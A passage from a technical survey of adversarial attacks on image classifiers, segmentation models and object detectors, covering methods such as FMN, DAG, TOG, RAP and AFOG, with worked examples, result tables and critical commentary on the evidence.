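Rony and colleagues also trained models on DDN examples. On CIFAR-10, their model had a robust accuracy of 67.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 39.9% at 1.0, compared with 56.1% and 24.4% for Mądry and colleagues' model. But Mądry and colleagues trained theirs to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, so an ℓ2 comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

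FMN's largest advantage was in the sparse norms. Pintor and colleagues compared it with the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. On one robust model for digits, the older attack had to change a median of 94 pixels, compared with 5 for FMN. On other models, the two attacks performed almost equally when each used its best settings for each image. When each used the same settings for all images, the older attack's median on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model rose from 8 to 28, and FMN's rose from 8 to 11.

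For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, FMN performed about as well as competing attacks, but sometimes worse on robust models. On the digit model just mentioned, its median ℓ2 distance was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images slowed its first steps.

FMN also did well against PGD at fixed budgets, fooling an ImageNet classifier on 65.8% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, compared with 61.7% for PGD. The corresponding ℓ∞ test used a budget of 0.0004, about a tenth of one 8-bit step, so saving the image in an 8-bit format would probably erase most of those perturbations.

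### Attacks since 2024

*σ-zero* (2024) improves the search for sparse perturbations. The ℓ0 norm counts changed values, and its gradient is useless because making an existing change slightly larger doesn't affect the count. The attack replaces the count with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can minimise. For example, the function δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001) is 0 for an unchanged value, about 0.09 for a change of 0.01 and almost 1 for a change of 0.5. After each step, the attack also sets the least important changes to zero, using a cutoff that it adjusts during the search. The paper reports better ℓ0 perturbations than earlier attacks on all the models and datasets tested.

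Tuning still matters for newer attacks. *HO-FMN* (2024) searches automatically for good FMN settings. It also starts with no limit on the size of δ, so the first steps can search among perturbations of any size.

Scionis and colleagues combine several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. Their method divides a total number of forward and backward passes among the attacks, repeatedly giving more to whichever attack improves the result most per extra pass. Some attacks received only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 passes, because running them longer rarely helped.

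They tested these combinations on 13 defended models that they had not used to choose the attacks, and compared each result with the lowest accuracy curve that their entire pool of attacks could produce. Under ℓ2, a combination with 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models. Under ℓ1, it did so on 8 models with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, the norm that researchers test most often, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 models, and AutoAttack remained stronger on the other 3.

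## Attacking many predictions with one perturbation

The attacks described so far have to change one prediction per image. A segmentation model makes a prediction for every pixel and many detectors make one for every proposal, so a single δ has to cause thousands or even millions of errors at once. If fₙ(x) is the label that the model gives to pixel or proposal n, the attacker now needs

fₙ(x + δ) ≠ yₙ for every n from 1 to N.

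Images in Cityscapes, a common collection of street scenes, have 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, point out that attacking such an image involves more than two million of these conditions. Some attacks on classifiers can't handle that many. The Carlini and Wagner attack, for example, uses binary search to find one constant c, and has no practical way to search for a separate constant for each pixel.

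### Adding up the losses

Attacks on many predictions usually give each prediction its own attack loss and optimise the sum. One backward pass computes the gradient of the sum, however many terms it has. But the gradients of the individual losses can conflict. Brightening a pixel may push one prediction towards an error and another away from one, and these effects partly cancel in the sum.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, calculated how much cancels. Suppose each of M losses has a gradient of typical length σ, and these gradients point in independent random directions. The gradient of the average loss then has a typical length of only σ/√M. With 100 predictions, a small perturbation raises the average loss a tenth as much as it could raise the loss of one prediction attacked alone. If every pair of gradients has a correlation of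 ρ, the length is

σ · √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

For ρ = 0.25 and M = 100, this is 0.51σ, and it stays above 0.5σ however many predictions we add. Correlation between the gradients therefore makes the attack much easier, and the gradients of neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated.

Mao and colleagues tested this on random subsets of the pixels that a Cityscapes model labels. As the subset grew, the gradient shrank and accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks rose, but the gains slowed as the subset included more neighbouring pixels. They concluded that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. The protection is weak in practice, though. Rony and colleagues made an ordinary Cityscapes model mislabel at least 99% of the pixels in every test image with changes of less than 0.55/255.

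Detectors have a further conflict because they predict each box's position as well as its class. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) found that the gradients of the classification and localisation losses differ in size and direction.

A step that helps to get the remaining pixels misclassified may also restore the correct label of a pixel that was already misclassified, so the attack has to keep checking every pixel.

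### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack for both tasks. An ordinary classifier has one target, the whole image, but DAG treats an image as a set of targets, each with its own classification. The targets are every pixel for segmentation and a selection of proposals for detection.

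DAG assigns a wrong label y′ₙ to each target and minimises

L = Σₙ [zₙ(yₙ) − zₙ(y′ₙ)],

where zₙ(c) is the logit of class c at target n. Lowering L reduces the logits of the correct classes and raises those of the assigned wrong ones. The attack works as follows:

1. Shuffle the list of classes at random so that no class keeps its place, and use the result to assign the wrong labels. All "dog" targets in an image might become "train", for example.
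2. Find the active set, which contains the targets that the model still classifies correctly.
3. For each active target, compute the gradient of the assigned wrong logit minus the gradient of the correct logit. Add these up to get r.
4. Multiply r by γ/‖r‖∞, with γ = 0.5, and add the result to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the active set is empty, or until the attack has taken 200 steps for segmentation or 150 for detection.

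The perturbation is the sum of all the steps, and DAG clips the final image to the valid pixel range of 0 to 255. According to the team's code on GitHub, 0.5 is the largest change to any pixel value in one step. The value with the largest gradient changes by that amount and the others change in proportion to their gradients, whereas a signed PGD step changes them all by the same amount.

A target leaves the active set as soon as the model gives it any wrong label, even one other than the assigned label. The assigned labels therefore guide the search, but the attack is untargeted by default.

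Ignoring targets that are already misclassified prevents them from dominating the gradient, as they do in PGD on the summed cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy is much larger for a badly misclassified pixel than for one that the model classifies correctly with high confidence. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) attributes the many steps that plain PGD needs on segmentation models to this imbalance. Later attacks reduce the weight of misclassified pixels more gradually.

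### An example with three targets

Suppose an image has two pixel values and three targets, A, B and C. A target's gap is its correct logit minus its assigned wrong logit, and we assume the target flips when its gap falls below zero. The gaps start at 0.6 for A, 2.0 for B and 3.0 for C. The gradients from step 3 of the attack stay fixed at (4, −1) for A, (−3, 4) for B and (2, 1) for C. Brightening the first pixel makes A easier to flip but B harder, so A and B conflict.

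All three targets are active at first, and their gradients add up to (3, 4). The largest entry is 4, so DAG multiplies the sum by 0.5/4 and changes the pixels by (0.375, 0.5). This lowers the gap of A by 4 × 0.375 − 0.5 = 1.0, of B by 0.875 and of C by 1.25, and only A flips. The table shows the full run.

| Step | Active targets | Summed gradient | Change to the pixels | Gap A | Gap B | Gap C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
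| Start | | | | 0.60 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | A, B, C | (3, 4) | (+0.375, +0.5) | −0.40 | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| 2 | B, C | (−1, 5) | (−0.1, +0.5) | 0.50 | −1.18 | 1.45 |
| 3 | A, C | (6, 0) | (+0.5, 0) | −1.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 4 | B, C | (−1, 5) | (−0.1, +0.5) | −0.60 | −1.98 | 0.15 |
| 5 | C | (2, 1) | (+0.5, +0.25) | −2.35 | −1.48 | −1.10 |

Step 2 leaves out A and flips it back to its correct class, and step 3 does the same to B. DAG rechecks every target before each step, so both return to the active set and the attack still succeeds.

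Dropping the flipped targets isn't always an advantage. In this example, DAG would have finished in three steps if it had used all three gradients at every step. Xie and colleagues say they use the active set because it reduces computation.

The final perturbation is (1.175, 1.75), with an ℓ∞ size of 1.75. A smaller change of (0.91, 1.19) would also have flipped all three targets. DAG does not find it because its loss has no term that penalises the size of the perturbation.

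### Why proposals are harder than pixels

Choosing the targets is easy in segmentation because the pixels' positions are fixed. In detection, the number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels, so an attack can't include them all.

Xie and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that works in two stages. A region proposal network suggests boxes, and a second stage classifies them. If an attack targets only the boxes suggested for the original image, the detector may still find the objects even when all those boxes are misclassified. This is because the perturbation also affects the first stage, which may then suggest different boxes that the second stage classifies correctly.

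DAG deals with this by attacking so many boxes that any new box is likely to be close to one it has already attacked successfully. The proposal network removes duplicate boxes with NMS, and raising the NMS IoU threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. For example, two 100 × 100 pixel boxes offset by 5 pixels horizontally and vertically have an IoU of 0.82, so NMS deletes one of them at a threshold of 0.70 but keeps both at 0.90.

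Of these proposals, DAG keeps those that have an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a confidence above 0.1 for that object's class. It ignores background boxes because it is designed to make the detector misclassify real objects rather than to create false detections.

The detector's mAP under attack fell as the NMS threshold rose, which supports the explanation. The attack also needed more steps because it had more targets to flip. Xie and colleagues noted in their conference slides that they attacked only detectors that first extract proposals and then classify them. Later attacks also target other detector designs and the box coordinates.

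### Results on the models of 2017

The segmentation models were fully convolutional networks (FCNs), an early design, built on the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG. The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN built on VGG and a smaller classifier, ZFNet. All the images came from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The table gives mIoU for segmentation on 736 images and mAP for detection on 4,952 images, in per cent. The last column gives results for the same perturbations with their rows, columns or both randomly shuffled.

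| Model | Original images | DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN, VGG | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, trained on VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG, trained on VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

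The attack may have defeated the segmentation models even more completely than these scores show. For simplicity, Xie and colleagues left the background pixels out of the attack, but background counts as one of the 21 classes in the mIoU. If every object class scored 0 and background scored 0.85, the mIoU would still be 0.85/21, or 4.0%.

DAG usually stopped well before its step limit. On average, it took 32 steps for the AlexNet segmentation model and 54 for the VGG one, compared with 47 for the ZFNet detector and 41 for the VGG detector, both trained on VOC 2007. These averages don't show a clear difference between segmentation models and detectors, although Xie and colleagues say that detectors are generally harder to attack because they have more potential targets.

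They also report that fewer than 1% of images failed to converge. Rony and colleagues found that the published code stops once 99% of the pixels are misclassified, because the attack rarely reaches 100%, even after hundreds of steps on a dataset like Cityscapes. An image may therefore count as converged when only 99% of its targets are misclassified.

### What the shuffled perturbation shows

Shuffling a perturbation moves its values to different positions without changing them, so its size stays the same in every norm. The shuffled versions had almost no effect. FCN-VGG lost 0.02 points instead of 61.4, and the VGG detector trained on VOC 2007 lost 0.46 instead of 63.2. Each result is an average over three shuffles. The harm to these models therefore depends on how the changes are arranged, not just on their size.

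Xie and colleagues attribute the effect to the perturbation's "spatial structure". But shuffling the rows and columns both breaks up the pattern within the perturbation and destroys its match with the objects in the image, so the control doesn't show which of these matters. Adding the intact perturbation to a different photograph, or shifting it by a few pixels, would help to separate the two. If it still caused errors, the pattern itself would be harmful.

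The control also doesn't show that the models are robust to noise in general, because it covers only small perturbations.

### The sizes that DAG reached

DAG has no perturbation budget, so only the number of steps and the valid range of pixel values limit the size of the perturbation. A segmentation attack that used all 200 steps could in principle change a pixel value by 100 out of 255. Mao and colleagues left DAG out of their tests because it has no budget. Clipping δ after every step, as PGD does, would add one.

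Xie and colleagues measured the size of each perturbation after computing it, using the root-mean-square length of the change to a pixel's three colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.0025 to 0.0030 for segmentation and 0.0015 to 0.0027 for detection. Changing every value by 8/255 would give 0.054, at least 18 times as large as these averages. The largest changes were much bigger than the average. In the paper's main example, which fools both a detector and a segmentation model, the stated limit on the change to any channel is 10/255.

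Rony and colleagues compared DAG with their own minimum-norm attack, ALMA prox, on newer models. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify at least 99% of the labelled pixels. The table gives the median ℓ∞ size of the perturbations in units of 1/255. DAG's largest step was set to 0.77/255.

| Model and images | DAG | ALMA prox |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, Pascal VOC | 5.69 | 0.32 |
| HRNet, Pascal VOC | 8.80 | 0.51 |
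| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 6.30 | 0.24 |
| SegFormer, Cityscapes | 8.83 | 0.33 |

DAG's perturbations were 17 to 27 times as large as ALMA prox's, so its results are weak evidence of how small a harmful perturbation can be. However, DAG needed far less computation, averaging about 62 backward passes per image compared with 500 for ALMA prox. Smaller steps reduced DAG's median perturbation sizes only slightly and made it fail on more images.

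A weak attack can still succeed on images where a stronger one fails. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, call DAG "rather weak". But on two models that earlier work had presented as robust, DAG was the most successful of three minimum-norm attacks, and ALMA prox failed on many images. They suspect that training had made these models' gradients misleading in a way that affected ALMA prox more than DAG.

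### Transfer between networks and tasks

Xie and colleagues also added perturbations computed on one model to the input of another. The table gives their results on 687 images that had labels for both tasks. Each column gives one tested model's scores, in mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the FCNs.

| Perturbation computed on | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG | FCN, AlexNet | FCN, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
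| None | 56.83 | 68.88 | 35.73 | 54.87 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 5.14 | 66.63 | 31.74 | 51.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | 54.96 | 7.17 | 34.53 | 43.06 |
| FCN, AlexNet | 55.61 | 68.62 | 4.04 | 54.08 |
| FCN, VGG | 55.24 | 56.33 | 33.99 | 4.10 |

Most perturbations did little harm to models other than the one they were computed for. The exceptions were the perturbations for two models built on VGG, an object detector and a segmentation model, which each lost about 12 points under the other's perturbations. The VGG detector's perturbations lowered the ZFNet detector's score by less than 2 points, so sharing an underlying network mattered more than sharing a task.

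Transfer was strongest between models with the same design but different training data. Perturbations from the ZFNet detector trained on VOC 2007 reduced the mAP of the version trained on both years from 61.07% to 22.15%. In segmentation, perturbations from FCN-VGG lowered the score of a newer model built on VGG from 70.72% to 45.16%, but lowered the score of a similar model built on the deeper ResNet-101 only from 76.11% to 73.98%.

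Adding together perturbations from different networks worked better against models that weren't used to compute them. R-FCN, another two-stage detector, had an mAP of 78.06% when built on ResNet-101. Perturbations from the ZFNet and VGG detectors trained on both years reduced this to 74.68% and 72.78% respectively, and their sum reduced it to 67.25%. Xie and colleagues suggest that different networks produce roughly orthogonal perturbations, which barely interfere with one another. But the sum is also larger than either perturbation alone. Shuffling it left an mAP of 77.71%, so unstructured noise of that size does little damage. Enlarging a single perturbation to the same size, however, might also have lowered the mAP further. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from combining networks.

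## Attacking object detectors

DAG makes a detector misclassify objects, but a detector can also miss an object, report one that isn't there or draw a box in the wrong place. An attacker might want the detector to miss a stop sign so that a car ignores it, or to report a false obstacle so that the car brakes for no reason. Most detectors have separate outputs for whether an object exists, where it is and what it is, so an attacker can choose the error by choosing which output to change.

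### Losses for vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build a family of attacks, *TOG* ("targeted adversarial objectness gradient"). They explain it with YOLOv3, a detector that divides an image into grid cells and predicts several candidate boxes for each cell. Each candidate has a position, a size, a probability for every class, and an objectness score C, the estimated probability that the box contains any object. The box's confidence is C multiplied by its highest class probability. YOLOv3 discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold and then applies NMS.

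Training lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

- The objectness loss is −ln C for a candidate that should contain an object, and −ln(1 − C) for one that should not.
- The box loss adds up the squared errors in the coordinates of the centre and in the square roots of the width and height.
- The class loss is −ln p for the correct class and −ln(1 − p) for every other class, where p is the probability of that class.

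TOG replaces the list of true objects with one the attacker chooses and runs PGD on the image. For a vanishing attack, the list is empty. The box and class losses apply only to candidates that should contain an object, so only the term −ln(1 − C) remains for each candidate, where C is its objectness score. Lowering this term pushes every score towards 0. A fabrication attack raises the same term, which pushes the scores towards 1. For mislabelling, the list contains the original boxes with new labels. Lowering the class loss then changes the predicted labels, while the box and objectness losses keep the boxes in place.

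Suppose one candidate box fits a stop sign exactly. Its centre is at (0.50, 0.50), its width and height are both 0.25 of the image, and its objectness is 0.90. Its class probabilities are 0.80 for "stop sign" and 0.10 for "umbrella". The detector reports boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. The table shows what each attack might do to this box. The fabrication row uses a second box, on an empty road, with the same class probabilities but an objectness of 0.02.

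| Attack | Change in the loss | Output that changes | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | stop sign, 0.72 |
| Vanishing | −ln(1 − C) falls from 2.30 to 0.22 | objectness, 0.90 to 0.20 | nothing |
| Fabrication | −ln(1 − C) rises from 0.02 to 2.30 | objectness, 0.02 to 0.90 | a false stop sign, 0.72 |
| Mislabelling | class loss for "umbrella" falls from 3.91 to 0.21 | "umbrella", 0.10 to 0.90; "stop sign", 0.80 to 0.10 | umbrella, 0.81 |
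| Box shift | box loss rises from 0 to 0.01 | horizontal centre, 0.50 to 0.60 | stop sign, 0.72, with an IoU of 0.43 |

The derivative of −ln(1 − C) with respect to C's raw score, before the sigmoid, is C itself. In a vanishing attack, a box with an objectness of 0.90 therefore contributes 45 times as much to the gradient of the loss as one at 0.02, all else being equal. This helps the attack because the second box is already hidden. It is a drawback in a fabrication attack, since the empty boxes whose objectness must rise contribute least at the start.

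In the original TOG report, the fabrication attack instead raised the whole loss for the objects that the detector had found, which creates false objects but also weakens the real ones. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, switched to the version described above and used the whole loss for an untargeted attack. In three of their four example images, the untargeted attack made the detector report false objects. In the fourth, which showed two cats, the detector reported nothing.

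The next table gives mAP in per cent, from the original report. The attacks took 10 steps of about 2/255 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. SSD is another detector that predicts boxes and classes directly, and the number after its name is the input size in pixels. The last two columns are for attacks that aim to mislabel each object as its most likely or least likely wrong class.

| Detector and images | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most likely | Least likely |
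|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Pascal VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| SSD300, Pascal VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512, Pascal VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

COCO contains everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Every attack brought mAP below 10%, so none of these detectors' outputs is clearly safe. However, mAP doesn't measure how often an attack produced the intended error. In a mislabelling attack, for example, mAP falls whether an object gets the chosen wrong label or vanishes.

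### One-stage and two-stage detectors

YOLOv3 and SSD are one-stage detectors, while Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector with a separate proposal network. In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) attacked the proposal network with a method called RAP. If that network proposes no useful regions, the second stage has nothing to classify. The attack also works on instance segmentation models, which outline each object separately, because many of them use the same kind of proposal network.

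RAP minimises the sum

Σⱼ [ln Cⱼ + ‖bⱼ − τ‖²]

over the proposals that the network considers to be objects. Here Cⱼ is the objectness of proposal j, bⱼ holds the four numbers that describe its box, and τ holds four large offsets. The first term lowers the objectness. The second distorts the boxes, so that any proposals that survive are in the wrong place or have the wrong shape.

The derivative of ln C with respect to the raw score is 1 − C, so RAP's objectness term has little effect on a proposal when C is close to 1, whereas TOG's vanishing loss has its largest effect there. Chow and colleagues compared four attacks on a Faster R-CNN model that scored 67.37% without an attack. TOG took 10 steps per image, while RAP and DAG needed more than 30. The weak effect of RAP's objectness term on high-confidence proposals may be one reason it needs more steps. UEA trains a separate network to produce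 perturbations, so it needs no optimisation for each new image.

| Attack | mAP (%) | Seconds per image | Largest change, ℓ∞ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 2.64 | 1.68 | 0.031 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 0.024 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 0.082 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 0.343 | 0.652 |

TOG left the detector with the lowest mAP of the four attacks, which is why Chow and colleagues call it the most powerful. But mAP under DAG was less than one point higher, and TOG's perturbations had 29 times the ℓ2 length of DAG's after adjusting for image size. UEA's result is also hard to compare, because its network produced 300 × 300 pixel images that had to be enlarged for this detector.

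TOG's main advantage is that it can attack more kinds of detector, because it needs only the detector's training loss. RAP, DAG and UEA all rely on a proposal network, so an attacker can't run them directly on YOLOv3 or SSD.

### Why these attacks carry over poorly to detection transformers

The original detection transformer, DETR, works in three steps. First, a backbone, usually a convolutional network, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors called tokens. An encoder then uses attention to update each token with information from the others. Finally, a decoder uses a fixed set of learned queries to extract information from the tokens, and each query predicts one object or none. During training, the model matches each true object to exactly one query.

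DETR therefore has no proposal network for RAP to disable, no dense map of objectness scores for TOG's vanishing attack to lower, and no NMS threshold for an attacker to raise, as DAG does, to get more proposals. An attacker can still run RAP or DAG on a convolutional detector and add the resulting perturbation to DETR's input, but such perturbations are much less effective against DETR. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) reports results in which RAP lowered the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) from 42.1% to 24.7%, and DAG lowered it to 28.6%. Both attacks used 50 steps and a budget of 16/255.

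Detection transformers are still vulnerable to attacks that use their own gradients. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, adapted FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack to DETR by applying them to its class predictions. They tested four DETR variants on COCO and on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, and found them about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors.

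They also designed an attack specifically for DETR. It first takes a small gradient step and then runs a modified Carlini and Wagner attack that minimises four terms:

- the squared ℓ2 distance from the slightly changed image
- the logit margin
- the negative of the error in the box coordinates
- the negative of a loss based on IoU.

The last two terms use predictions from every decoder layer as well as the final output. DETR's decoder refines its predictions layer by layer, so attacking the intermediate layers can disrupt the refinement before it finishes. The first term measures distance from an image that the attack has already changed, so a low value slightly understates the distance from the original.

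Nazeri and colleagues used a transfer rate to measure how well perturbations carried over between models. The rate is the drop in average precision on the tested model divided by the drop on the source model. If a perturbation lowers the source model's average precision from 42 to 2 and another model's from 44 to 24, the rate is 20/40 = 0.5. Rates were high among the DETR variants but limited for Faster R-CNN. High transfer among the four variants is not surprising, because they have the same design and differ mainly in the depth and resolution of their backbones.

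### AFOG: learning where to concentrate the noise

Yahn and colleagues proposed an attack for both transformers and convolutional detectors, called the attention-focused offensive gradient (AFOG). It optimises a perturbation P together with a map A that makes the perturbation stronger or weaker at each pixel:

adversarial example = x + A ⊙ P, clipped to the budget.

The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying each entry of A by the matching entry of P. All entries of A start at 1, and P starts as random noise. The attack treats the detector's predictions on the original image as correct, and its loss measures how far the boxes and class scores have moved from them. At each step, AFOG updates P by the sign of its gradient, as PGD does, and A by its normalised gradient.

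By the chain rule, the gradient for an entry of A is the pixel's gradient multiplied by the current value of P. If P is +4 at two pixels with gradients of 0.5 and 0.01, the gradients for A are 2 and 0.04. A therefore grows 50 times as much at the first pixel, where the perturbation does more damage. If P were −4 at the first pixel, it would change the pixel in the wrong direction, and A would shrink there until P changed sign.

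This "attention" map is part of the attack, not the detector, though it resembles a transformer's attention. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow another to change more. AFOG changed about 97% of the pixels when attacking DETR-R50, by 4.4/255 on average. The map mostly affects how quickly each pixel moves towards its limit, which matters because the attack has only 10 steps.

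At a budget of 8/255, AFOG lowered the mAP of DETR-R50 from 42.1% to 4.1%. Across 12 detection transformers, the learned map reduced mAP under attack by 15.1% on average and 30.6% at most, compared with the attack without it. These reductions are relative, so a 15% reduction would lower an mAP of 5.0% to 4.25%.

The choice of loss could matter much more. Yahn and colleagues also tested a vanishing version, AFOG-V, which uses an empty list of objects, and a fabrication version, which tries to turn all the detector's low-confidence predictions into confident ones. The vanishing version beat standard AFOG on 11 of the 12 models. Standard AFOG reduced the DETA detector's mAP from 62.9% to 25.6%, while the vanishing version reduced it to 3.7%. AlignDETR's mAP was 18.1% under standard AFOG and 1.6% under the vanishing version. Anyone who tested these models only with standard AFOG would have greatly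 overestimated their robustness.

AFOG was about as strong as TOG on convolutional detectors. TOG was stronger on YOLOv3, where it reduced mAP to 0.56% compared with 2.28% for AFOG, but AFOG was slightly stronger on SSD300 and Faster R-CNN. AFOG took 1.45 seconds to attack one image on DETR-R50 and 54 seconds on EVA, a detector with over a billion parameters.

When AFOG failed, the object it missed was usually the main subject of the image, such as a person. Yahn and colleagues found that the map had concentrated on the wrong pixels in the failed examples they examined. They also looked at attention in DETR's last encoder layer, where a token on an elephant took most of its information from the rest of the elephant before an attack. This pattern had disappeared by the eighth step of a successful attack but remained in the failed attacks.

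### Attacking the encoder's attention directly

AFOG disrupts the encoder's attention only as a side effect of attacking the output. In the August 2026 preprint *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues made this disruption the goal. Their attack uses the detector's output only once, to find the objects in the original image.

For each token t, an attention layer computes a score z_s for every token s, including t itself. A softmax turns these scores into weights, which the layer uses to average information from all the tokens. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The attack works as follows:

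1. Run the detector on the original image and select all tokens inside boxes with a confidence above 0.5.
2. For each selected token and each head, record the row of scores and compute a corrupted target row from it.
3. Use PGD to minimise the mean squared difference between the current scores and the target, (1/S) Σ_s (z_s − z*_s)², averaged over the selected tokens and the heads. S is the number of tokens, and z* is the target row, which stays fixed.

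There are four ways to compute the target row. The table shows the attention weights that each would produce for a row with four scores.

| Target | What it does | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original row | 3, 1, 0, −1 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Dispersion | sets every score to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Re-ranking | subtracts each score from the highest, which reverses the order | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 |
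| Permutation | shuffles the scores | 0, 3, −1, 1 | 0.04, 0.83, 0.02, 0.11 |
| Peak-suppression | gives the lowest-scoring token the highest score, and all others the lowest | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 |

The loss uses the scores before the softmax because the weights after it can have tiny gradients. The derivative of a weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is 0.14 for a weight of 0.83 but only 0.001 for a weight of 0.999. Cross-entropy has a similar problem with overconfident classifiers. The dispersion attack reduced DETR-R50's mAP to 0.97% using the scores and to 7.96% using the weights.

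The attack extends to DINO, a later detection transformer with deformable attention, in which each token uses only a few sampled points of the image. A softmax still produces the weights for those points, so the attack can use the same four targets.

All four targets worked. The table gives mAP in per cent after 10 steps at 8/255, the same settings as AFOG. The DINO model uses a Swin-L backbone.

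| Perturbation | DETR-R50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| AFOG | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Dispersion | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Permutation | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| Peak-suppression | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Re-ranking | 1.28 | 1.44 |

Random noise with the same budget lowered DETR-R50's score by only 2.2 points, so the damage comes from the optimisation, not the size of the change. The attack also beat AFOG's full-strength result on DETR-R50 with a quarter of the budget, or with half the steps.

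Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the attention itself, because four very different corruptions have a similar effect. I don't think the experiments establish this, because the perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder and so may damage the features as well as the attention. The random-noise control can't separate the two explanations, since unoptimised noise does little harm to either the features or the attention. A more direct test would be to overwrite the attention scores inside the model without changing the image, and check whether detection still fails. Jayasundara and colleagues leave the question of how corrupted attention affects the predictions to future work.

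The comparison with earlier attacks also has weaknesses. Jayasundara and colleagues copied the results for AFOG and the other attacks from the AFOG paper, which had taken many of them from earlier work. Their main table mixes white-box attacks on the tested model with attacks computed on surrogate models. For example, DAG's 28.6% on DETR-R50 measures how well its perturbations transfer from another model, not how strong DAG is when it can use the target model's gradients.

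They also chose the corruption target separately for each model in that table, using dispersion for DETR and re-ranking for DINO. With dispersion, the score on DINO is 4.73% instead of 1.44%. In a second experiment they used dispersion for every model, and AFOG's results were much closer to theirs on some models. The table below gives mAP for seven of the eight models they tested. It also includes the vanishing version of AFOG, which Yahn and colleagues had tested on the same models but which the preprint leaves out of its comparison.

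| Model | No attack | AFOG | AFOG-V | Attention attack (dispersion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

The attention attack and standard AFOG were almost equal on the ConvNeXt and EVA backbones. AFOG-V was stronger than the dispersion attack on all five DINO models in the table, but re-ranking beat it on Swin-L, with 1.44% against 2.4%, and might do so on other backbones. The evidence therefore supports a clear advantage for the attention attack on the original DETR, but not on detection transformers in general.

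The attack worked on any of DETR's six encoder layers. Attacking only the last layer reduced mAP to 0.97%, and attacking any other single layer reduced it to between 2.57% and 7.36%. Attacking all six at once was no better than attacking the last one alone.

### What a fall in mAP means

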